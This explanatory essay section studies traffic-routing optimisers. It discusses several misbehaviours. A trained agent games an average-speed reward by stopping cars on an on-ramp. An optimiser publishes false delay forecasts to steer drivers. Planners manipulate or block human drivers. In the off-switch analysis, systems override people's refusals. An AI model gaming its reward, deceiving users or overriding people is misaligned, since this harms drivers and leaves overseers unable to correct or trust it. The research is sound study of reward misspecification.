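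The same thing can happen on an invented bridge. In the next hour, 1,000 drivers will head for the bridge, which can carry 400, so 600 must divert. Until now, the system has recommended only detours that cost no extra time, and 80% of drivers have followed them. It asks all 1,000 drivers to divert and predicts that 800 will. This detour takes six minutes longer, however, and compliance falls by five percentage points for every extra minute:

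80 − 6 × 5 = 50

Only 500 drivers divert, so the bridge receives 100 cars too many. More data of the same kind would not have helped, because nothing can be learned from detours that leave drivers no worse off about how they respond to detours that make them worse off.

A poor model of people can make coercion look like the only thing that works, so how the designers correct the model affects what the system does next. If they only replace 80% with 50%, the new model implies that no message can divert 600 drivers, which makes closing the bridge to some of them look necessary. If they also account for how long the detour takes, the system can find a gentler solution, because extra green time that cut the detour to four minutes would raise compliance to 60%, which is enough.

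### Forecasts that change the traffic

A published prediction can change people's behaviour. In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues formalised this problem as performative prediction. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats deploying a model that makes such predictions as an intervention, much like a change of policy, because the predictions help cause the outcomes.

Suppose the app also forecasts the delay on the bridge. Drivers subtract the forecast from the six minutes the detour adds, and every 50 excess cars delay each crossing by one minute. The table shows the resulting traffic, with both detours and delays included in the total.

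| Forecast delay (min) | Drivers who divert | Actual delay (min) | Total extra time (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 2 | 4,000 |
| 1 | 550 | 1 | 3,750 |
| 2 | 600 | 0 | 3,600 |

If the app publishes the previous day's delay as its forecast, the forecast can alternate between zero and two minutes and be wrong every day, but a forecast of one minute comes true. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) explains that Perdomo and colleagues call such a prediction performatively stable because it matches the outcomes that follow when people act on it.

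An optimiser free to choose the forecast, however, would announce a two-minute delay that never happens. This would save 150 minutes of travel time a day compared with the accurate forecast, at least until drivers noticed and started to discount its warnings. The compliance figures behind this saving would then no longer hold. The Lucas critique therefore limits manipulation as well as honest planning, but only after drivers have had time to learn.

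*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that predictions can be well calibrated on the outcomes they cause and still maximise performative risk, the average loss on those outcomes. Checking a routing system's forecasts against the traffic is therefore not enough to show that the system helps drivers.

Some predictions create their own evidence. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* cites research on the Black-Scholes-Merton option-pricing model, which "made itself true" by shaping how traders behaved. At the crossing, a system that predicts few pedestrians may give them so little green time that they walk elsewhere, which confirms the prediction. The paper argues that institutions should respond with continuous engagement instead of looking for an equilibrium. That seems right for the pedestrians, since the mistake would never show up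 in the crossing's data.

### Removing the reward for controlling people

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove a harmful incentive without writing a better reward. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. A path-specific objective scores each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under a chosen default. The agent may still affect that part but gains nothing by doing so.

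In their demonstration, an agent can reach an ice cream by a long path, which earns 1 because the ice cream melts, or by a short path, which earns 10. A person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and collects 10. When the designers mark the person's position as delicate, the agent values the short path as though the person were still blocking it, and takes the long one. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. A large enough penalty for pushing would also have worked, but only because the designers of this small world knew exactly what to forbid.

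Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated recommender system whose users grow more interested in whatever they see. It reduced the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but some drift remained, and even random recommendations caused some. The method removes the agent's reason to change the delicate part, so it protects people only where actions taken for other reasons rarely do harm. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability and say it seems hard to prove.

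If designers mark the driver's entire choice as delicate, an app that only gives advice has no incentive to recommend good routes, because its advice works only through that choice. Designers would therefore have to separate what drivers know from what they are able to do. The system could then raise its score by telling people about a faster road, but not by closing the slower one. It would score the closure of the narrow street as though the mother could still stop there, so closing the street would not raise the score. The system might still retime the lights for the main road and make her trip impractical as a side effect.

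The method also requires an estimate of what people would have done under the default, which is another model of human behaviour and can go out of date. Beyond a single time step, experiments alone cannot identify the effects that a path-specific objective requires. Designers can calculate these effects in a simulator, but the results depend on how well the simulated drivers resemble real ones.

### Treating an override as evidence

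Drivers sometimes override a route for reasons the system doesn't know. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a machine benefits from letting people override it. In the game, a robot tries to help a human but is unsure whether a certain action would. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human either allow it or press the off switch.

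Let U be the action's value to the human, with zero for switching off. A rational human allows the action only if U is not negative. The robot's expected gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, is therefore

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

which is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action might help and might also harm. An override is useful to such a robot because it prevents a mistake.

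Suppose a routing system estimates an 80% chance that a new route would leave a driver better off by the equivalent of 10 minutes, and a 20% chance that it would leave her worse off by the equivalent of 20, because she needs the pharmacy on the old route. Imposing the new route has an expected benefit of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 minutes. Offering it has an expected benefit of 0.8 × 10 = 8 minutes, because she will refuse it if she needs the pharmacy.

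The advantage of offering the route shrinks if she makes mistakes. If she chooses wrongly with probability e, the offer is worth 8 − 12e, so imposing the route is better once e exceeds one third. If the system assigns a 99% probability to the route being good, imposing it is better once she errs more than about 2% of the time. If it assigns 100%, imposing the route is better if there is any chance that she errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that deference is sometimes wrong, and say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to show an off switch to a toddler travelling alone. But a system that assigns a high probability to its route being good and a high error rate to its users will override them, whether or not that probability is justified.

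A router with a fixed instruction to minimise travel time has no uncertainty about its objective. It treats a driver's refusal only as non-compliance, not as evidence about whether the objective was right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that even an uncertain robot gains nothing by waiting for a human's decision if it models that decision as a random event unrelated to the action's value. A router that assumes a flat 80% compliance rate models drivers this way.

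A better model would account for why drivers refuse detours. On the invented bridge, 20% of drivers refuse even a detour that adds no time. Saving time can't be their reason, so perhaps they distrust the app or need something on the usual route. Their refusals reveal more about what the objective omits than refusals by drivers who don't want to lose six minutes.

Later work has relaxed some of the game's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the human's errors typically unrealistic, and works out the robot's choice for arbitrary ones. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is not fully rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty may not be enough, as the driver's example shows. The 2025 analysis covers a single exchange,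 but a commuter may use the same app every day and learn from its mistakes.

Routing systems also serve more than one person. In Pigou's two-road example, a driver's refusal to take the wide road is good evidence of what that driver wants. It saves the driver about half an hour but slows down everyone on the narrow road. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave a game with a second human to future work, so their theorem does not settle how much one driver's reasons should count against other drivers' lost time.

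## Simulation experiments: the car that blocks the on-ramp

The theory shows when holding people back can raise an optimiser's score, but not whether a trained agent will learn to do it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* by giving agents slightly wrong objectives in four simulated settings. Each agent's policy was a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers (parameters) that training tunes to earn more reward. In one setting, cars join a motorway from an on-ramp. When the reward was average speed, agents with small networks merged, but agents with larger networks stopped on the ramp and stayed there.

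### Inside the simulator

The traffic experiments ran in Flow, software for training agents that builds on the traffic simulator SUMO. Most of the cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a widely accepted approximation of human driving. A simulated driver goes as fast as possible but slows down when too close to the car in front. In the model's usual form, the driver's acceleration is

a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

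where v is the driver's speed, v₀ is the speed the driver would like, s is the gap to the car in front, and s\* is the gap the driver wants, which grows with speed. The constants a and δ set how briskly the driver accelerates. On an empty road, the last term vanishes and the driver speeds up until v equals v₀. Behind a stationary car, the driver stops at the desired gap. There the speed term is zero and the gap term is one, so the acceleration is zero, and the driver waits for as long as the car ahead does.

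The agent drives a few automated vehicles among these cars. It receives the position and speed of each vehicle and of the cars directly ahead and behind, and it sets the vehicle's acceleration. It can't close a road or give anyone directions, but it can block a ramp by stopping a vehicle there.

The true objective was short commutes with little acceleration. Pan and colleagues replaced it with four proxies.

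| Proxy | Type of error | Did the true reward fall? | Was the fall abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too small a penalty for acceleration | Weighting | No | No |
| Too small a penalty for lane changes | Weighting | Yes | Yes |
| Average speed instead of commute time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |

A proxy has a weighting error when it measures the right things but gives them the wrong relative weights. It has a concept error, which Pan and colleagues call "ontological", when it uses the wrong quantity to capture the right idea, such as measuring congestion by average speed instead of commute time. It has a scope error when it covers too small an area or too short a time. For example, a city that monitors speed only on its highways, because monitoring every road costs too much, may push congestion onto local streets.

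When the proxy was average speed, the small networks learned to merge by slightly slowing the other cars. The larger networks stopped their vehicles before the merge. Cars on the motorway, which greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to make room, so average speed rose. But the average commute became much longer, because the passengers in the stopped vehicles never reached their destinations. The agent controlled these vehicles directly, and the simulation represented the passengers only by their travel time, so they had no way to refuse.

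### When blocking pays

Invented numbers show how the average can reward this. Suppose 20 cars travel along the motorway at 30 metres per second while one car stands still on the ramp. The average speed is

(20 × 30 + 0) / 21 = 28.6

If the ramp car merges and all 21 cars slow to 27 metres per second, the average is 27. Stopping the car therefore raises the proxy by 1.6.

If each car has 2,700 metres to travel and the ramp car merges, all 21 trips take 100 seconds each, for a total of 2,100 seconds. If it stays on the ramp, the other 20 trips take 90 seconds each, for a total of 1,800, so the group loses time once the ramp car's own trip exceeds 300 seconds. Holding the car for a minute until a gap opens could save time overall, which is the purpose of real ramp meters, but holding it indefinitely can't. Average speed doesn't reflect this difference, because a stopped car counts as zero whether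 it has waited ten seconds or ten minutes.

With five cars held on the ramp, the average falls to 600/25 = 24, so blocking is worse than merging if merging would still give everyone 27. On that assumption, blocking gives a higher average than merging when one or two cars are held, but not three. However, five merging cars might slow the motorway more than one does. If they slowed everyone to 23, blocking would again give the higher average. The same objective can therefore lead to good behaviour in one test and a blocked ramp in another, depending on how many cars are on the ramp and how much they would slow the motorway by merging.

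### Larger networks and sudden changes

Pan and colleagues tested nine proxies. The three other settings were restrictions during an epidemic, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and the video game Riverraid. As they increased the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the setting, five of the nine proxies led to a lower true reward. In four cases, the true reward fell abruptly as the agent's behaviour changed. Three were the traffic cases in the table, and the fourth was an epidemic agent whose reward ignored the political damage from restrictions.

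The other four proxies did not cause this kind of harm. In Riverraid, for example, agents rewarded for surviving without shooting also tended to collect more points as their networks grew, because they lived long enough to pass more checkpoints. A wrong objective can therefore work well enough, and an engineer who had tried only small networks at the merge would have thought that average speed worked well enough too.

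Finer control had a similar effect to a larger network. When Pan and colleagues let a traffic agent choose its acceleration in smaller steps, the proxy reward stayed about the same but the true reward fell.

The researchers also tried to detect bad policies without measuring the true reward. Their detectors compared a new policy's actions with those of a smaller network that people had checked. For the average-speed proxy at the merge, the best of three detectors rated a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one 71.4% of the time. The worst did so 52.7% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks, so none would have been a reliable alarm.

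### The same proxy at a junction

Average speed can also be a good proxy. In *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control*, Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues (2020) trained agents to control the traffic lights at a simulated copy of a junction in Greater Manchester. They tried a range of rewards and judged every agent by how many seconds the average car spent stopped. For each reward, the table gives the result of the best of ten training runs.

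| What the reward measured | Light traffic | Near capacity | Above capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed, scaled by demand | 6.1 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| Average speed | 6.2 | 8.6 | 15.0 |
| Queue length | 6.6 | 9.0 | 16.2 |
| Time spent stopped | 6.6 | 11.9 | 26.3 |
| Cars clearing the junction | 28.0 | 51.2 | 55.7 |
| None (conventional signals that respond to sensors) | 8.7 | 14.8 | 27.9 |

Agents trained to reduce the time cars spent stopped did worse on that same measure than agents trained on speed. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues suggest that this is because speed describes only the present, which suits the learning algorithm better than a total that depends on the past, and because speed also accounts for cars that crawl without stopping. A designer who knows the true objective may therefore still have a practical reason to train on a proxy.

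The agent could have kept the main road's light green indefinitely, much as the car at the merge held up the ramp. This probably would not have improved its score, because the side roads were busy and a long queue of stopped cars would have pulled the average down, as the five cars on the invented ramp did. The researchers left pedestrians out of the simulation, along with the part of the signal cycle that lets them cross. Pedestrians therefore had no effect on the score, and the low waiting times do not show how an agent would treat them.

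*Deep Reinforcement Learning to Maximize Arterial Usage during Extreme Congestion* (Dutta, Jain and colleagues, 2023) compared two rewards on a simulated 2.6-mile stretch of Interstate 5 near Seattle. The agent used message signs to send drivers off the freeway at one of two exits, and they rejoined it further on after taking local roads. One reward was average speed and the other was the number of vehicles that stayed on the freeway. Training was stable with the speed reward but unstable with the vehicle count. When the agent was trained on speed, the vehicle count also rose at first, then fell as the agent increased speed further by sending more cars off the freeway. In a scenario where an accident closed one lane, the count fell throughout training.

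The best agent raised average speed in the accident scenario by up to 21%. This figure comes from road sensors, so it doesn't show whether the drivers who took the detour arrived any sooner. Dutta and colleagues protected the local roads by allowing the agent to direct traffic from the right-hand lane to each exit for at most 30% of any ten-minute period.

### Flaws that nobody planted

Pan and colleagues put the flaws into their objectives on purpose, so their results can't show how often engineers make such mistakes by accident. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) looked for unintended flaws in the rewards from 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They devised eight simple checks for common flaws. Most of the rewards, and often all of them, failed the first three.

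The first check is for rewards that hint at how to drive instead of measuring the result. Designers add these hints because much of a drive's value becomes clear only at the end, which slows learning. At least 13 of the 19 publications did this, for example by rewarding a car for staying near the centre of its lane or penalising it for changing lanes. But a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues advise designers to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them".

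The second check asks whether the reward ranks two drives in the same order as people would when people agree which is better. The third works out how much risk the reward makes acceptable. Suppose a car earns 10 for completing a trip, loses 90 for a crash and gets nothing for staying parked. If p is the probability of a crash, driving and staying parked are equally good when

10 × (1 − p) = 90 × p

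which gives p = 0.1. With this reward, a car would set off even if it had a 9% chance of crashing. Few people would accept that risk, although a loss of 90 against a gain of 10 may look cautious on paper.

This review makes the planted flaws more believable, since researchers evidently write flawed rewards by accident. However, it covers research on driving a single car, not managing traffic. A reward that fails a check may also still produce acceptable driving, just as four of Pan and colleagues' nine proxies produced acceptable behaviour in their own settings.

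### Staying close to human driving

Designers who can't write down the true objective can still limit how far an agent departs from behaviour they know. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw and colleagues require a proxy to correlate positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that arise under a reference policy. They include this requirement to capture why a proxy looks reasonable to its designer. Someone who pictures ordinary traffic will accept average speed as a measure, because higher speeds there go with shorter commutes. An agent counts as hacking its reward only if it earns less true reward than the reference policy, which for the merge was a standard model of human driving.

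At the merge, Laidlaw and colleagues found a clear positive correlation between speed and the true reward. Pan and colleagues had found a negative correlation, but over whole runs of their own agents. The findings are compatible because the correlation depends on who is driving. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so data on human driving contain almost no cases in which a stuck car keeps the average speed high.

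Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much an agent improves the true reward:

G_true ≥ (1/r) · [G_proxy − √((1 − r²) · D)]

Here r is the correlation, and the two G's are the gains over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations. D is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how differently the two policies divide their time among combinations of situation and action. If the new policy spends a share p of its time on a combination and the reference policy spends a share q, D is the sum of p²/q over all combinations, minus 1. The theorem applies only if the new policy does nothing that the reference policy never does.

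Suppose r is 0.8 and human drivers spend 0.1% of their time stationary on the ramp. If a new policy raises this to 0.2% and otherwise divides its time as they do, D is about 0.001 and the square-root term is about 0.02. If the new policy spends 5% of its time there, D is about 2.4 and the term is 0.93. The policy would then have to raise the proxy by more than 0.93 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any improvement in the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues apply this in training by subtracting a penalty proportional to √D from the proxy reward.

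The table gives the median true reward at the merge over five training runs, with each penalty at its best strength. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Human-like reference policy | −2,280 |
| Trained on average speed, no penalty | −57,380 |
| Trained on average speed, penalty for different actions only | −1,290 |
| Trained on average speed, penalty for different situations and actions | −1,150 |
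| Trained on the true reward | −930 |

Without a penalty, the result was about 25 times as bad as ordinary driving. With the fuller penalty, the agent achieved about 84% of the improvement gained by training on the true reward, even though its own reward still contained the flaw. Another version, which used a different measure of divergence and compared only situations, was less reliable. Its median was good, at −1,340, but its standard deviation was 22,600, so at least one of its five runs must have gone badly wrong.

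A city would find the method harder to apply. The best penalty strength is the one that gives the highest true reward, which a real designer may be unable to measure. The formula for setting the strength in advance requires the correlation r, which also depends on the true reward. The penalty also preserves the reference policy's flaws. If current signals rarely give pedestrians enough time to cross, an agent that stays close to them will probably have the same flaw.

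### Penalties for a full ramp

Designers can also add the cars on the ramp to the objective. Mehamlia, Farhi and Bouali (2026), in *Ramp Metering Control via Hybrid State Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a simulated ramp meter. Their agent chooses how long the light stays green in each cycle, and its reward is

1.5v_m + v_u + 0.5v_d − 2o_m − o_u − q − 20C

The v's are speeds at the merge, upstream and downstream, as fractions of the speed on an empty road. The o's measure how densely cars occupy the road at the merge and upstream, and q is the fraction of the ramp that the queue fills. C is zero until the queue fills 90% of the ramp, then rises steadily to 1 when the ramp is full.

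These weights penalise a full ramp heavily. The speed terms can add at most about 3 and the density terms can subtract at most about 3, so motorway conditions can change the reward by about 6 in any one step. The last penalty reaches 6 when the queue fills 93% of the ramp, and 20 when the ramp is full. But Mehamlia and colleagues call it a "soft penalty" that does not guarantee that the queue will stay on the ramp. It lowers the agent's reward for some actions, but it can't remove cars that have already joined the queue.

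In 50 simulated hours of traffic, the queue under the agent overflowed the ramp for an average of 68.8 seconds per hour. Under ALINEA, an established controller that adjusts the flow from the ramp to keep the motorway at a target density, it overflowed for 455.7 seconds. With no meter, it overflowed for 1.48 seconds, but total travel time was 577,190 seconds, compared with 421,540 under ALINEA and 373,633 under the agent. The agent's overflow varied widely, with a standard deviation of 95.6 seconds, so some hours were much worse than the average. The simulation covered only a short stretch of motorway and its ramps, so it did not record which drivers the queue delayed in the streets behind the ramp.

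Another agent with the same reward but less detailed information about individual cars had less overflow, at 44 seconds, and a slightly longer total travel time. So the reward alone did not determine how much of the burden fell on the ramp, though each agent trained only once and chance may explain some of the difference. Neither agent could close the ramp completely, because the shortest green light they were permitted to choose lasted five seconds.

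### Drivers who never object

In Pan and colleagues' simulation, a driver behind a stopped car waits. A real driver on a blocked ramp might reverse, squeeze past on the hard shoulder, phone the police or panic, and any of these could end the blockage quickly or cause a crash. The Intelligent Driver Model includes only speeds and gaps, so the experiment can show that an agent learns to block the ramp, but not how long the blockage would last with human drivers.

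Dutta and colleagues did allow for disobedience, by randomly choosing some of the cars that their trained agent had diverted and sending them back to the freeway. Average speed dropped sharply when compliance fell from 100% to 80%, and only a little further at 60%. But a driver was as likely to refuse a quick detour as a slow one, and no driver learned from a bad experience. The test therefore shows how much the agent depends on compliance, but doesn't predict how many drivers would comply.

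Real objections can also reveal what an objective leaves out, if someone connects them to the objective. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that operators update for as long as a system runs. The document records what the system optimises and why, which other measures the operators watch, how the system has failed, and which events should trigger a review. Its changelog lists every revision and the reason for it.

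Their sample report for a freeway controller shows how such a record might help. In it, officials notice that the controller behaves differently near diesel vehicles, so they start tracking how many use an off-ramp. At a later meeting, they note that diesel traffic and congestion there have both fallen significantly, and they make no substantial changes. Then residents complain about noise and air pollution from diesel vehicles on their streets. The officials review the changelog, conclude that the controller has been discouraging those vehicles from using the off-ramp, and set up a task force to recommend adjustments.

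## Simulation experiments: vehicles that plan around human reactions

Pan and colleagues' agent learned by trial and error what happened when it stopped on the ramp. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016), Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues instead built the driver's reaction into the plan from the start. Their simulated car predicts how a nearby driver will respond to each of its possible moves, then picks the move with the best predicted outcome. They wanted to avoid the excessive caution of cars that only predict where others are going and stay out of their way. Such cars drive defensively, and people find them hard to read.

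### Predicting the driver's best response

The method puts one optimisation inside another:

u_C\* = argmax R_C(x, u_C, u_D\*(x, u_C))

u_D\*(x, u_C) = argmax R_D(x, u_C, u_D)

Here x is the current state of the road, u_C is the car's planned actions and u_D is the driver's. R_C and R_D are the car's and the driver's rewards, and "argmax" means the choice that gives the highest reward. The second line gives the driver's predicted best response to a given plan, and the first gives the plan the car chooses. Sadigh and colleagues obtained R_D by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain how people are observed to act.

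Suppose an automated car needs to change lanes and another driver is in the way. The car's reward is 6 for merging behind her, 10 for merging ahead if she brakes, and −100 for merging ahead if she doesn't, because the cars collide. Her reward is −5 for braking and −100 for a collision, so her best response to the car merging ahead is to brake. The car merges behind her if its planner models her as an obstacle moving at constant speed, and ahead of her if its planner predicts her best response.

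The planner doesn't count her loss of 5. If it subtracted that loss, merging ahead would be worth 5 and the car would merge behind. The plan also depends on her paying attention. If she fails to brake with probability p, merging ahead is worth 10(1 − p) − 100p, which drops below 6 once p exceeds about 3.6%. A planner that assumes she always makes her best response sets p to zero.

In the simulations, the car merged in front of another driver to slow her down or to reach its own goal sooner. It blocked two lanes so that a driver would move to a third, and it backed up slightly at a junction so that the other driver would go first. Nobody had programmed these manoeuvres as signals. When the car merges ahead to save time, it has an instrumental control incentive over the other driver's braking, but when designers reward it for slowing her down, changing her behaviour is the objective.

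Sadigh and colleagues also tested the planner with human participants, and the results suggest that it could change drivers' behaviour as planned. This supports their model of the driver, at least in those scenarios, but it doesn't show whether drivers minded, because a driver who brakes for a car cutting in matches the prediction either way. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, a later account of this work, describes the interaction as a leader–follower game with the car as leader. On a real road, a driver who knows that the car will avoid a collision could take the lead instead.

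### Testing what a driver wants

*Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) uses a less rigid model of the human driver. She is noisily optimal, so she is more likely to choose better responses but not certain to. The car may not know her driving style or attentiveness, and it can earn reward for reducing this uncertainty as well as for making progress. At a junction, for example, it inches forward to see whether the other driver will let it through. Such probing worked significantly better than passive observation.

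A car that only observes other drivers can misjudge what they want, because its own behaviour limits what they do. A driver stuck behind a slow car gives no sign of wanting to go faster, so the car treats her current speed as the one she prefers. In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), a simulated car tests how fast the human driver wants to go. If her preferred speed is above a cutoff, such as 23 metres per second, the car approaches the widest gap in the inner lane and brakes, and the driver moves over. This may well suit a driver in a hurry, but the car has to block her first.

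*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) argues that planners based on game theory are making cars more aggressive, and that this matters because people are not perfectly rational and will react to the aggression. It proposes adding courtesy to the car's objective, and reports that courtesy also helps to explain how people drive. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) considers a car and a driver in adjacent lanes who must swap places within a limited distance. The planner still predicts the driver's response, but maximises a reward that combines both their interests. In the lane-change example, that would send the car behind the driver.

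In *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018), automated cars influence individual human drivers to arrange traffic so that the road can carry more of it. The paper acknowledges that optimising such a car's reward can "implicitly manipulate" the human driver's actions. Each car considers its influence on one driver and treats everyone else's actions as fixed, so it doesn't account for drivers further back who may have to brake in turn.

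### Routing some cars to influence the rest

A planner can also influence drivers from a distance, by changing how crowded each route is. Suppose 30% of the cars in Pigou's two-road example are automated, and a city sends them all to the wide road. The narrow road now carries 70% of the traffic and takes 42 minutes instead of 60, so human drivers save 18 minutes each, while passengers in the automated cars still travel for 60 minutes. The average trip falls from 60 minutes to 47.4, close to the optimum of 45.

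*Learning How to Dynamically Route Autonomous Vehicles on Shared Roads* (Lazar, Bıyık and colleagues, 2019) used reinforcement learning to train a planner for changing traffic. At each step, the planner observes how many human-driven and automated cars are on each stretch of road and which lanes accidents have closed, then divides the automated cars entering the network among the routes. It minimises total travel time, calculated by adding up the number of vehicles in the network over time. Stopping a car indefinitely, as Pan and colleagues' agent did, would therefore worsen the score at every step.

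Human drivers in this model move gradually towards quicker routes. At each step, a route's share of drivers changes in proportion to

old share × e^(−η × expected travel time)

where η sets how fast drivers react. If two routes start with equal shares, drivers expect one to take two minutes longer, and η is 0.1 per minute, the quicker route's share rises to 55% at the next step and to 60% at the one after.

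On networks of parallel roads, the trained planner reached the best equilibrium possible with selfish human drivers, both from a congested start and after an accident. Two other control methods failed to reach it. Without the planner, high demand or accidents led to severe congestion. Besides getting human drivers to change routes, the planner can help by choosing where to concentrate automated cars. In Lazar and colleagues' simulations, these cars can keep shorter gaps, so a road can carry more traffic when more of its cars are automated.

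As in Pigou's example, passengers of automated cars may have slower trips than selfish drivers. In Lazar and colleagues' analysis, a route without selfish drivers is never quicker at equilibrium than the routes they use, and it may be slower. Lazar and colleagues assume that a city can coordinate with the fleet's owner, perhaps through incentives. An owner who refused would probably route the fleet to benefit its own customers.

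### A fleet that serves its own passengers

Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2024), in *Social impact of CAVs*, studied such a fleet. (CAVs are connected and autonomous vehicles.) In their simulation, 1,000 drivers choose between two routes every day. With q_A cars on one and q_B on the other, the travel times in minutes are

t_A = 5 · [1 + (q_A/500)²]

t_B = 15 · [1 + (q_B/800)²]

After 200 days, a centrally controlled fleet replaces some of the drivers. Every morning it predicts perfectly how many human drivers will take each route, then divides its own cars to get the best value of

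a · (fleet's total travel time) + b · (human drivers' total travel time)

The researchers chose a and b to represent five objectives, and compared travel times before the change with those on days 301 to 400.

| Objective | a | b | Small fleet | Large fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1 | 0 | Fleet gains, drivers lose | Both gain, drivers more |
| Social | 1 | 1 | Fleet loses, drivers gain | Both gain if the fleet is very large |
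| Altruistic | 0 | 1 | Fleet loses, drivers gain | Fleet loses heavily, drivers gain |
| Malicious | 0 | −1 | Fleet gains, drivers lose | Traffic may oscillate and both lose |
| Disruptive | 1 | −9 | Fleet gains, drivers lose | Traffic may oscillate and both lose |

A small fleet optimised only for short trips behaves much like one optimised to delay everyone else, because both put their cars on route A. Drivers could not tell from the traffic which objective the fleet had.

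The losses to drivers are small. A rough calculation uses the researchers' default settings but leaves out daily learning and random choices. It gives an average trip of about 15.2 minutes before the fleet arrives. With a selfish fleet of 100 cars, the fleet averages 14.3 minutes, saving each car about 50 seconds a day, and the remaining human drivers average 15.4 minutes, losing about 14 seconds each. The average over everyone rises by about seven seconds, so the fleet makes the network less efficient.

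A larger selfish fleet bears more of the congestion it causes, so it sends some of its cars to route B, which benefits the drivers who stay on A. With moderate traffic, the change from harm to benefit came when the fleet reached about 25% of all cars. When the fleet includes every car, selfish and social objectives are the same. The fleet then puts about 60% of cars on A, which is the system optimum, though trips are less equal. *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers* (Jamróz, Akman and colleagues, 2025) gives a shorter account of the same experiment and again concludes that some regulation might become indispensable.

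### Vehicles that learn at the same time

Automated vehicles can also disrupt traffic without a common plan. *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025) simulates 22 vehicles that choose between a shorter route without priority and a longer one with priority. The average trip takes 53.1 seconds if all the vehicles take the shorter route and 65.9 seconds if they all take the longer one. Both patterns are user equilibria.

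The researchers then replaced 10 of the 22 drivers with automated vehicles, each rewarded only for keeping its own trip short. A single automated vehicle had quickly learned to do what most drivers did. When several learn at once, each one tries different routes and so changes the travel times the others learn from. Some algorithms began to fail with as few as three to five automated vehicles.

Starting from the better equilibrium, five of the seven algorithms never settled. Under these, the 12 remaining human drivers had average travel times of 66.2 to 71.5 seconds and the automated vehicles 67.9 to 72.1, leaving both groups worse off. The other two algorithms, IPPO and MAPPO, came much closer to the original travel times, but only after lengthy training. Each training episode represents a day, so the 8,000-episode runs equal about 22 years of daily commuting. Training in a simulator would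 spare real drivers, but Psarou and colleagues argue that no simulator yet models people's route choices accurately enough.

Starting from the worse equilibrium, human drivers appear to gain, averaging 60.2 to 62.6 seconds compared with 65.9 before. Most of this gain probably reflects which vehicles remained human, because under IPPO and MAPPO the human drivers averaged about 62.5 seconds even though the average over all 22 vehicles was still 65.9. Compared with 62.5 seconds, none of the seven algorithms saved human drivers more than 2.3 seconds.

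Central coordination raised human drivers' average to 83.9 seconds when it started from the better equilibrium, but with IPPO it lowered the average over all vehicles to 39.5 seconds when it started from the worse one. The latter is well below the 53.1 seconds that the paper calls the system optimum, so either the figure or the label must be wrong.

### How the human model changes the results

These simulations model drivers differently. In Sadigh and colleagues' simulation, the driver responds immediately to a single car. Lazar and colleagues' drivers gradually leave slow routes. Jamróz and colleagues' drivers learn only from trips they have taken, and each has a fixed preference for one of the two routes. In Psarou and colleagues' main experiment, drivers keep the route they settled on before the automated vehicles arrived.

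The selfish fleet's gain depends on drivers' preferences. In the rough calculation above, route A takes about 14 minutes before the fleet arrives and route B about 17.5, but a third of drivers stay on B because they prefer it. The fleet uses the capacity they leave free on A. If drivers cared only about time, they would switch until both routes took 16.4 minutes, and a small fleet could gain nothing because drivers would switch routes to offset its choices. Jamróz and colleagues found a similar pattern in their simulations, where selfish fleets gained most when drivers' preferences varied widely. They call this variation "perception bias", although someone who prefers a quieter road has not necessarily made a mistake.

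Psarou and colleagues repeated their experiment with drivers who have a 10% chance of switching routes. The table gives human drivers' average travel time, in seconds, in runs that start from the better equilibrium.

| Learning algorithm | Drivers keep their routes | Drivers sometimes switch |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 51.2 | 78.0 |
| IPPO | 55.9 | 74.1 |
| QMIX | 66.2 | 63.2 |
| VDN | 67.1 | 72.1 |
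| IQL | 67.9 | 63.6 |
| MASAC | 70.1 | 68.8 |
| ISAC | 71.5 | 66.4 |

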